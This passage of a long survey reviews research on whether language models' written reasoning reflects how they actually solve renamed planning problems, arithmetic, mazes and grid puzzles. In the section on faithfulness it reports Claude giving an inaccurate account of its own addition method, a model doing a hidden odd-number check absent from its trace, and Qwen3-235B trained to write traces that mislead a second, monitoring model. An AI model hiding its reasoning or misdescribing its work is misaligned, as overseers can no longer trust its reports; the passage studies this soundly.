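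o1-preview's drop from 97.8% to 52.8% is less informative because, as in the Tower of Hanoi, a moderate increase in errors per action is enough to halve the score. For a plan of eight actions, these scores correspond to about 99.7% and 92% accuracy per action. The model may have followed the same procedure in both versions but lost track more often when "craves" meant "is on top of".

The choice of names also makes a large difference. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote 14 further sets of names, and QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across them. It did worst when the new words formed a story of their own, such as planting and harvesting, and better when the words were largely unrelated. Misleading words therefore seem to interfere with the solution, as well as removing helpful associations. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the original Mystery problems, and its safety filter flagged them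 as possibly dangerous. Scoring those refusals as zero would not have measured the model's planning ability.

Random strings disguise a problem without adding misleading meanings. In Valmeekam and colleagues' test, o1-preview still solved fewer problems with random strings (37.3%) than with misleading words, but the prompt format also differed. With one set of random strings, QwQ recognised the problem as Blocks World, translated it and finished in about 2,000 tokens, whereas other sets took it 15,000 to 20,000. A high score on a disguised problem can therefore mean that the model recognised the original.

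With the other sets, the traces did not mention Blocks World. To see what changed inside the network as QwQ reasoned, Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded its internal activity whenever an action's name appeared in a trace. They averaged this activity into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the action at that point. At first, the vectors for "attack" and other substitute names for "pick up" had little in common. They became more similar over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, while the vectors for different actions moved apart.

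The researchers then took vectors from late in successful traces and inserted them early in new ones. Accuracy rose, most with vectors averaged over many sets of names. This suggests that the model had built a representation of what each action does, largely independent of its name, and used it to solve the problem. The gains were small on average and reached at most about 10 percentage points for some sets. Inserting random noise in the early layers also helped, perhaps because it weakened the words' usual meanings.

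When QwQ's base model read the same traces, its vectors changed in almost the same way, so the ability to adapt to new names does not seem unique to the reasoning model. The reasoning model produces a trace long enough for the adaptation to happen, and it can make use of it. The base model could not handle such long texts, and inserting the vectors into it did not noticeably improve its performance.

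*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), an online forum post, treats o1-preview's jump from almost nothing to 52.8% as important evidence of general reasoning, though it concedes that o1 uses much more computation per problem than earlier models. Valmeekam and colleagues were more cautious because the gains did not extend to harder tests. Even with ordinary names, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of problems with 6 to 20 blocks, and it recognised only 27% of impossible problems as impossible.

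Both limits are real, but the first concerns the size of the problem, and solutions of 20 to 40 actions leave more room for mistakes. The second is more damaging because o1-preview produced a full plan in 54% of the impossible cases, and checking the final position against the goal should have led it to reject those plans.

### Which gaps have closed

The best models now solve renamed problems almost as well as the originals. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with a 2026 model) tested models on 360 newly generated problems of eight kinds, including Blocks World with up to 477 blocks. The disguised version replaced every name with a random string. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked the plans.

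| Model | All problems, ordinary names (of 360) | All problems, random names | Blocks World, ordinary names (of 45) | Blocks World, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 (standard) | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes, and on the disguised problems it almost matched the best conventional planner, which solved 234. GPT-5 lost 26% and R1 lost 41%, so training a model to reason does not by itself eliminate these losses.

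Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces show that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, including Blocks World, from their structure alone, but never recognised the other four. It lost 7 of 141 successes on the kinds it never recognised and 7 of 104 on the others. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost a larger share on the kinds it never recognised. The result is good evidence that it can plan without familiar names or a remembered domain, although it used many more tokens to do so and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit.

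The traces also describe a procedure for Blocks World, in which Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block and works for any number of blocks. It can take more actions than necessary, because it takes apart stacks that were already right, but the test accepted any valid plan.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), also updated with newer models, reports more mixed results. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, 96.8% of the ordinary Logistics problems and 97.5% of the disguised ones. GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% of Mystery Blocksworld, and its Logistics score fell from 49.3% on the ordinary version to 7.3% on the disguised one. Its ordinary Logistics score is so far below o1-preview's 94% that the model may have run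 with little or no reasoning. The grading was also less reliable, because a language model judged the plans. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores varied by 6 to 10 percentage points.

The cipher results are older, and the latest model they cover is o1-preview. The leading models of late 2026 may not have the same gap in performance between probable and improbable messages.

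### The comparison with people

A common reply to these tests is that people are also slower and less accurate with unfamiliar encodings. Most people would decode a shift of 1 faster than a shift of 12, and guess the last letter of "stay" after working out the first three. They would probably also take longer to plan with "feast" and "succumb" than with "unstack" and "put down".

A commenter on the forum post makes a related point using the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people get it wrong when the cards show letters and numbers, but psychologists have found that people do much better when a rule of the same form is about who may drink alcohol. Human reasoning therefore depends on familiar content too. The commenter adds that such experiments mostly measure quick first answers, which are more like a standard model's direct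 answer than o1's long reasoning.

The reply is a good objection to the claim that a system that does worse on unfamiliar wording cannot be reasoning, but it does not explain GPT-4's scores of 82%, 2% and 76% on shifts of 1, 2 and 3. Someone who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 by counting would not fail at a shift of 2. A fair test would give people and models the same words at all 25 shifts and compare how their accuracy varies with the shift, since overall accuracy also depends on patience and time. People who count should be least accurate around the middle shifts, and only those who know the shift of 13 by heart should show a peak there.

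## Addition, multiplication and mazes: whether the written steps are the real procedure

With the familiar shift of 13, GPT-4 often wrote down wrong letters and then gave the right word, so those letters cannot have been the only source of its answer. A trace or an explanation is faithful if it reports the procedure that produced the answer. Researchers have tested faithfulness by looking inside the network as it calculates and by changing the written steps to see whether the answer changes.

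### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a standard model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the network in which 30 million "features" replace the original neurons. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, so the researchers could see which features activated others.

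"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

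When researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers repeated their analysis on this longer conversation and found that the same two paths had produced the answer. Claude had described the method taught in schools instead of its own. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

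Claude's real method works for small numbers because it gives the right sum whenever the rough estimate is off by less than 5. With ten-digit numbers, however, the estimate would have to be within 5 of a sum in the billions. The school method works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed Claude's account of using it would expect Claude to generalise to larger sums better than its real method allows.

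The method does carry over to new wording. The same last-digit feature was active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's publication year is 1959 plus its volume number. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that this kind of analysis gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish are successes. But *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), an earlier study of single neurons, also describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a small rule of thumb. One neuron mainly raises the probability of the tokens "5", "005" and "05", and the researchers classified it partly as a detector of results from 4 to 6.

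### Multiplying without writing

Multiplication is harder to do in one go because each digit of the product depends on many pairs of digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors $a_i$ and $b_j$. Digit $k$ of the product is then the last digit of

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

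where $r_k$ is the carry to the next place. For 36 × 59, the units place gives 6 × 9 = 54, so write 4 and carry 5. The tens place gives 3 × 9 + 6 × 5 + 5 = 62, so write 2 and carry 6. The hundreds place gives 3 × 5 + 6 = 21, and the product is 2,124. With two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on 10 of the 16 digit pairs.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave less than 1% accuracy, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. The network learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the four in the middle.

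They then trained a two-layer network on examples with the written steps, removing more of them as training went on until only the question and the answer remained. This network reached 100% accuracy. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the results needed for each digit of the answer. The network therefore used partial products, as a person does on paper, but its output showed only the answer.

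Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to these long-range dependencies. When they also trained a network to predict the running sum $\hat{c}_k$, it learned to multiply without seeing written steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this explanation, arguing that the dependencies are long only because the digits are written in a single line. On a two-dimensional grid, it argues, every step of long multiplication is local, and a network with 321 parameters is then enough. Both explanations concern how easily a network learns the method, and neither implies that a transformer cannot carry it out.

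Small language models that answer directly lose accuracy quickly as the numbers get longer. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them on 16,991 multiplications. Google's Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of two-digit by two-digit problems, 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit problems and 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit problems.

Wrong answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B were off by only 1.1% on average. When the model got the tens digit wrong, it still correctly made it odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. For 36 × 59, a typical mistake would be 2,144 instead of 2,124. Such errors would make sense if the model, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimated the answer's size separately from working out its exact digits. But the odd-even pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Gemma and Llama, so these models probably don't all multiply the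 same way.

Larger models do much better. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) turned off reasoning in 13 models, showed them ten solved examples and made them answer immediately. The tasks included multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations. They repeated both tasks with the numbers from 1 to 100 written out before each answer. This filler was the same for every problem, so it could not contain intermediate results.

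| Model, reasoning off | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler | Nested arithmetic | Nested arithmetic with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 97.0% | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 95.1% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 77.9% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
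| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 30.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |

The table is a poor ranking of the models because the researchers could not control how each provider ran them. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on multiplication through a provider but 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves. Comparisons within one model are more reliable. In one such comparison, counting to 100 first raised Claude Opus 4.5's multiplication score by ten percentage points.

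More room to calculate can't fully explain why the extra tokens help. In one test on another model, Qwen3-235B, filler still helped with multiplication when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from drawing on the question. Those tokens couldn't have been used to work out the answer, so they must have helped in some other way.

### Multiplying in writing

A reasoning model can write the same calculation out line by line. For 3,417 × 2,586, the trace might contain these partial products:

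| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 3,417 × 6 | 20,502 |
| 3,417 × 80 | 273,360 |
| 3,417 × 500 | 1,708,500 |
| 3,417 × 2,000 | 6,834,000 |
| Sum | 8,836,362 |

A reader can check each line separately and find the first mistake, which is impossible with a bare answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems with 1 to 10 digits. Some problems were in ordinary decimal and others in base 7, which carries at 7 instead of 10, so 5 + 6 is written 14. As with uncommon cipher shifts, the procedure is the same but the inputs are much less familiar. Each model attempted 50 problems of every type and size, 32 times each.

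On decimal addition, every model solved every problem at least once, even with ten digits. On base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. Here are some of the base-7 results for three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs:

| Model size | Problem | Digits | Solved on first attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Addition | 3 | 8% | 98% |
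| 7 billion | Multiplication | 4 | 0% | 26% |
| 14 billion | Multiplication | 6 | 14% | 84% |
| 1.5 billion | Multiplication | 7 to 10 | 0% | 0% |

Despite its low score in the first row, the model evidently had a workable procedure for the addition but rarely carried it out without a mistake. The sum of two three-digit numbers in base 7 can take several hundred values, so 32 blind guesses would almost never find it. Some of the model's failures may have been correct sums in the wrong notation, because Liu and colleagues counted decimal answers as wrong.

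The multiplication scores may also understate what the models can do. Answers in base 7 averaged 7,391 tokens and the limit was 10,240, so some attempts probably reached the limit before they were finished.

Correct written lines still don't prove that the model used them to get the answer. Suppose a researcher changes 273,360 to 273,260 in the trace above and lets the model continue. If the final answer drops by exactly 100, the model used that line. If the answer stays the same, the model either noticed the mistake or got the answer some other way. Researchers have run experiments like this on mazes and mathematics problems.

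### Traces swapped between mazes

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, from the group that tested models on renamed blocks, trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, explains the use of small models. It may not be possible to check the traces of large reasoning models directly, but a program can verify a trace that follows the fixed format of a known algorithm.

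The algorithm was A*, a standard way of finding shortest paths. It scores each cell it discovers as the number of steps from the start plus the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly takes the lowest-scoring cell from its list of cells to explore, marks it as closed and adds its free neighbours to the list, until it closes the goal. The trace records each of these operations.

The researchers trained three kinds of model on the same 500,000 mazes. For the first, each maze came with only the correct path. For the second, each maze came with its A* trace, followed by the path. For the third, each maze came with the correct path and a trace from a different maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each model found a valid path.

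| Training mazes and traces | Loop-free mazes | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves carved by a random walk | Randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, no traces | 10.0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

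Training on traces helped a lot, but it hardly mattered whether the traces belonged to the right maze. The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct traces on most test sets and much better on some. Repeating the random-walls training from a different random start gave a similar result.

Further training with reinforcement learning, of the kind used for DeepSeek-R1, did not fix the traces either. For the model trained on mazes with random walls and correct traces, accuracy on that type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

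Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can improve a model's answers without being meaningful, and that consistency in the training traces may matter more than their content. They do not rule out that some traces are meaningful.

The experiment is convincing on the main point, because nobody could read a swapped trace as the reasoning behind the answer. The evidence from models trained on correct traces is weaker, because one malformed line makes a whole trace invalid, even if the rest is sound. Even so, when the model trained on loop-free mazes answered correctly on such mazes, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. The advantage of swapped traces may also be partly due to formatting. Across the test sets, 31% of the traces from the model trained on random walls with correct traces had formatting errors, compared with 4% for the version trained on swapped traces.

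Whether the result carries over to large reasoning models is much less certain. The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from a huge amount of text, using 50,000 loop-free mazes:

| Training | Loop-free mazes | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves carved by a random walk | Randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
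| No traces | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues regard these preliminary results as largely consistent with the first experiment, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy far above that of the untrained model. But training on paths alone also did this, and the content of the traces seems to have mattered for this model. Compared with training on paths alone, swapped traces added almost nothing and lowered accuracy on the caves, whereas correct traces raised accuracy on long corridors by 21 percentage points.

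Large reasoning models also learn to write traces largely through reinforcement learning rather than by imitating an algorithm. However, rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that the trace describes the solution. The swapped-trace maze models also improved under reinforcement learning, and one reached 99.5% on loop-free mazes without ever writing a valid trace.

### Changing a trace midway

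*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) examines how existing reasoning models use their traces. The researchers interrupted nine open models partway through their own correct traces. The main test used 600 mathematics problems that all the models could solve. At one of five points in the trace, the researchers made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false fact or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model continued from there eight times, and it counted as having recovered if at least five of the answers were correct.

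One problem asks for a two-digit number that meets this condition: putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the condition in the problem.

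Most models nearly always recovered, except the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. In a test with the changes 30% of the way through, it recovered in 65.3% of cases, compared with 99.3% for QwQ-32B. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which model had begun it. The small model recovered in only 67.1% of cases when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, while QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% when it continued the small model's.

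These results are evidence against the text being mere padding. The models expressed far more doubt after false or irrelevant text than after a correct step from another model, so they responded to what the text meant. Wrong steps also made the rest of the trace 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models. Earlier changes tended to do more damage, perhaps because the model had fewer correct steps to rely on.

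The style of the trace mattered as well as its meaning. The most harmful change was to have another model paraphrase the trace so far, which kept the content but reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt from the usual 15% or so to below 8%. The models then continued in the same confident style. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased only the first tenth, the traces of most models became about 60% shorter. The models probably lost accuracy because they checked less.

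A model that recovers from a false line may be working out the answer in its written steps, as it appears to, or it may already have reached the answer internally. The second explanation is plausible for easy problems, and the researchers had chosen only problems that every model could solve. Baherwani and colleagues cite work showing that researchers can sometimes read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before it is apparent in the trace.

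### Problems that need the written steps

The written steps are more likely to be part of the real procedure when the network can't find the answer without them. Multiplication is a poor test of this because a network can compute all the digit products at the same time. Nested arithmetic is a better test because each operation needs the result of the one inside it. Without writing any steps, Qwen3.5-397B solved 99.3% of the multiplications but only 18.9% of the nested expressions.

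In the running-total and rearrangement tasks described earlier, models failed on long chains of steps when they had no written intermediate results. The written results must therefore help cause the answer on such problems.

The length at which this happens depends on the model. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the nested expressions without a reasoning trace, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

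Even when a model needs its written trace, the trace may be an incomplete or misleading account of how it reached the answer. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply as usual but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. When the model wrote filler text before answering, it correctly replied "N/A" in 44.5% of such cases, compared with 33.5% without the filler, though nothing it wrote showed that it was checking for odd numbers.

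In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-235B by rewarding correct answers with traces that would mislead a second model. It learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", continue to a wrong conclusion, and then give the first answer anyway. This shows that training can produce such traces, but not that ordinary reasoning models usually do. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, studied a more common problem, in which a trace influences the answer but the model does not report that it did.

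### Justification and cause

A trace can support the claim that the answer is justified and the separate claim that the written steps caused it. In Quanta Magazine, John Pavlus describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that logically follow from each other. A reader can check whether the steps follow without knowing anything about the network. The four partial products and their sum prove that 3,417 × 2,586 is 8,836,362, whether the model used them or already had the answer.

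To find out whether the written steps produced the answer, researchers have to intervene by changing a line, erasing the trace or altering the network's internal activity. Valid steps alone are weak evidence that they produced the answer, and fluent steps that nobody has checked are weak evidence that they are valid or that they produced it. The swapped maze traces neither justify the path nor describe how the model found it, but anyone can easily verify the path by following it through the maze.

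Whether the written steps need to match the model's real procedure depends on the purpose. A checked derivation is enough for someone who needs one correct product. Predicting whether the model can handle longer numbers requires knowing its real procedure or testing it on longer numbers. Researchers run a similar test on grid puzzles when they compare a model's stated rule with the grid it produces. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, but it gives no reason to expect the model to add two twenty-digit numbers correctly.

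## Grid puzzles: the rule behind a correct answer

In most of the problems so far, the prompt included the rules or the model had already learned them. In a grid puzzle, the solver has to work out the rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a change, and then apply it to a new grid. A program can easily check the answer, but several different rules may produce the same correct grid.

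The best-known puzzles of this kind are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 as a test of humanlike general intelligence. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, introduced a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each. Counting each test grid as a task gives 30 tasks per concept and 480 in total. The designers meant the tasks to be easy for people and used each concept in many settings, so a solver who understands "inside and outside" should be able to handle all 30 of its tasks.

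### Scores in text and in images

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025, since revised) gave these tasks to three reasoning models and asked for both the finished grid and a rule in plain English. The models received the puzzles either as images or as text, with each colour written as a number from 0 to 9. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. The human participants, from the original ConceptARC study, saw images.

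| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models, medium effort** | | | | |
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| **Standard models** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 9.2% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested |
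| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested |
| **People** | | | 73.0% | |

When the grids were given as text, o3 did slightly better than people. It failed almost completely on grids given as images unless it could run code, probably because image-processing software helped it read them. Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium added nine percentage points with text but nothing with images.

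The standard models did far worse than the reasoning models, and formatting explains little of the gap. When the researchers also accepted correct grids in the wrong format, Claude's text score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, but GPT-4o's stayed at 14.6%. Reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap, because no two of these models differ only in reasoning.

### Two tasks and the rules for them

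In one task, the grid contains several coloured objects, and the rule is to remove the top one and the bottom one. Claude and a human participant both gave this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. It fits all the example grids but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule was to remove every object of the smallest size, which does not fit all the examples.

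Beger and colleagues classify Claude's rule as correct-intended, Gemini's as correct-unintended and o3's as incorrect. A correct-unintended rule works on the examples but does not use the concept the designers had in mind.

In another task, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is the colour of the middle cell. o3 gave the intended rule. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by colour number and take the second-smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Gemini gave a very similar rule, and both happened to produce the correct grid.

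Two constructed examples, which are not from the study, show when Claude's rule works and when it fails:

| Constructed row | Colour numbers | Middle colour | Second-smallest of the rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green, red, blue, yellow | 3, 3, 2, 1, 4 | red (2) | red (2) |
| green, green, blue, red, yellow | 3, 3, 1, 2, 4 | blue (1) | red (2) |

Green appears twice in each row, so the rarest colours are 1, 2 and 4, and the second-smallest number is always 2. Swapping two neighbouring cells changes the middle colour but not the answer from Claude's rule. If the colours were renumbered so that red was 1 and blue was 2, the first row would look the same, with red in the middle, but Claude's rule would give blue.

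### How often a right grid came with the wrong rule

Members of the research team classified the rules by hand. These are the shares among correct grids only:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3, text, with Python | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text, with Python | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
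| Claude Sonnet 4, text, with Python | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 0% |
| o3, images, with Python | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When o3 worked with text grids and without Python, almost a third of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people, the figure was about 7%, or 9% excluding unclassified rules.

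Many of the unintended rules used the colour numbers, which are only labels. Others replaced a concept with a feature that happened to correlate with it. For example, in a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. People's rules referred to objects and shapes more often than the models' rules did, and to cells, rows and values less often.

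A model may not have used the rule it states, as Claude's account of its addition showed. Beger and colleagues therefore compared each grid with its stated rule, and over 90% matched in every setting they checked. When the grid is correct, a match is weak evidence that the model used the stated rule, because the intended and unintended rules then usually give the same grid. For example, a model could have picked the middle cell and described its choice oddly.

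The published shares imply that o3, in text with Python, got 96% of its grids right when it stated the intended rule but only 55% when it stated an unintended one. The gap was also about 40 points for the other two models. If the unintended rules were just odd descriptions of the intended procedure, the two accuracy rates should be about the same. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap, since they could lead to both stranger rules and more mistakes. But o3's text grids matched its stated rules 98% of the time, so many of its wrong grids must be what the unintended rule produces.

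### Too high in text, too low in images

Comparing the share of correct grids with the share of all 480 tasks for which the model stated the intended rule shows how well accuracy reflects the model's ability to find that rule. The intended-rule figures below for text, and for o3 on images without Python, are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Correct grids, text | Intended rules, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
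|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 55% | 5.6% | 30% |
| o3, with Python | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Python | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Python | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles are given as text, accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, because shortcuts can also produce correct grids. Accuracy does not overstate this for Claude, which found the intended rule as often as o3 did with Python, even though its accuracy was 20 points lower. Claude got fewer correct grids from shortcuts, and it more often stated the right rule but gave a grid that was marked wrong, sometimes because of formatting.

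When the puzzles were presented as images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Grading is all or nothing, so one misread cell makes a grid wrong. With Python enabled, visual errors such as a wrong grid size, a misplaced object or a mistaken colour affected 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Accuracy therefore understates how well the models infer rules, though it fairly measures whether they can do the whole task from an image.

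In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated perception from reasoning by having a model describe each image individually before looking for the rule. This raised GPT-4o's score on a set of small grid puzzles from 8% to 20%. In a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-4o failed 44 without the descriptions, and the researchers traced 39 of those failures to misreading the images. They classified each failure by its earliest mistake, so some of the 39 may also have contained uncounted reasoning errors. With the descriptions, GPT-4o still failed 37 tasks, and the number of reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Misreading images also can't be GPT-4o's only problem, since it solved just 14.6% of the ConceptARC tasks in text.

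Writing out the grid causes errors in text too. For the concept "clean up", the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce everything else. On these tasks o3, working in text with Python, solved 47% and people solved 89%. On "count", where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 solved 80% and people 61%. Some of o3's failures on "clean up" may therefore be execution errors, as in the Tower of Hanoi. But "clean up" also had one of the highest shares of unintended rules, so execution errors don't explain all of the failures.

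### How far to trust the classification

Deciding whether a rule is "intended" takes judgement. When four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. This agreement is high enough to compare a 22% share with a 3% share, but not to rank models whose shares differ by only a few points.

The main results also come from one run per task. The researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times in text without Python, and a model's rule got the same label all three times in only about 55% of cases. The totals hardly changed between runs, so the overall shares are more reliable than any single example, such as Claude's second-smallest rule, which it may not produce again.

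The human comparison has a bigger gap. The original study collected rules only from people who had solved the task, so nobody knows how often people found the right rule and then made a mistake, or how often an unintended rule led them to a wrong grid. People also never saw the number version, and they might have used numerical shortcuts too if they had been given rows of digits.

To test how the numbers affect a newer model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". In two runs on the original ARC tasks, accuracy was 77% and 81% with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. They suspect that the model has become too closely fitted to the usual encoding. That is plausible, but an unfamiliar encoding can also cause more slips without any change of rule, as with the renamed blocks. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the tasks with the symbols.

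### More tests of the same rule

Testing a model on several grids per task can expose a shortcut without anyone having to judge how the model words its rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates new tasks for the 16 concepts, and used it to make 1,600 tasks with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open reasoning model they tested, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

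Either a shortcut that works on some grids or the right rule applied with occasional errors would produce this pattern. A model that uses the right rule and has a 90% chance of writing each grid correctly would complete all ten only 35% of the time. The study did not classify the models' rules, so it can't distinguish between the two causes.

The same model scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, so it may have seen those tasks in training. But the new tasks also differ from the old ones in design. For example, they show counts as stripes drawn over the input grid, and Qwen's score for "count" fell from 91% to 33%.

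*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a follow-up from the group behind the rule classification, tested whether a model can use a rule in several ways. On 400 ARC tasks, five newer reasoning models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Programs checked all the answers, which avoids the problem of judging rules by their wording.

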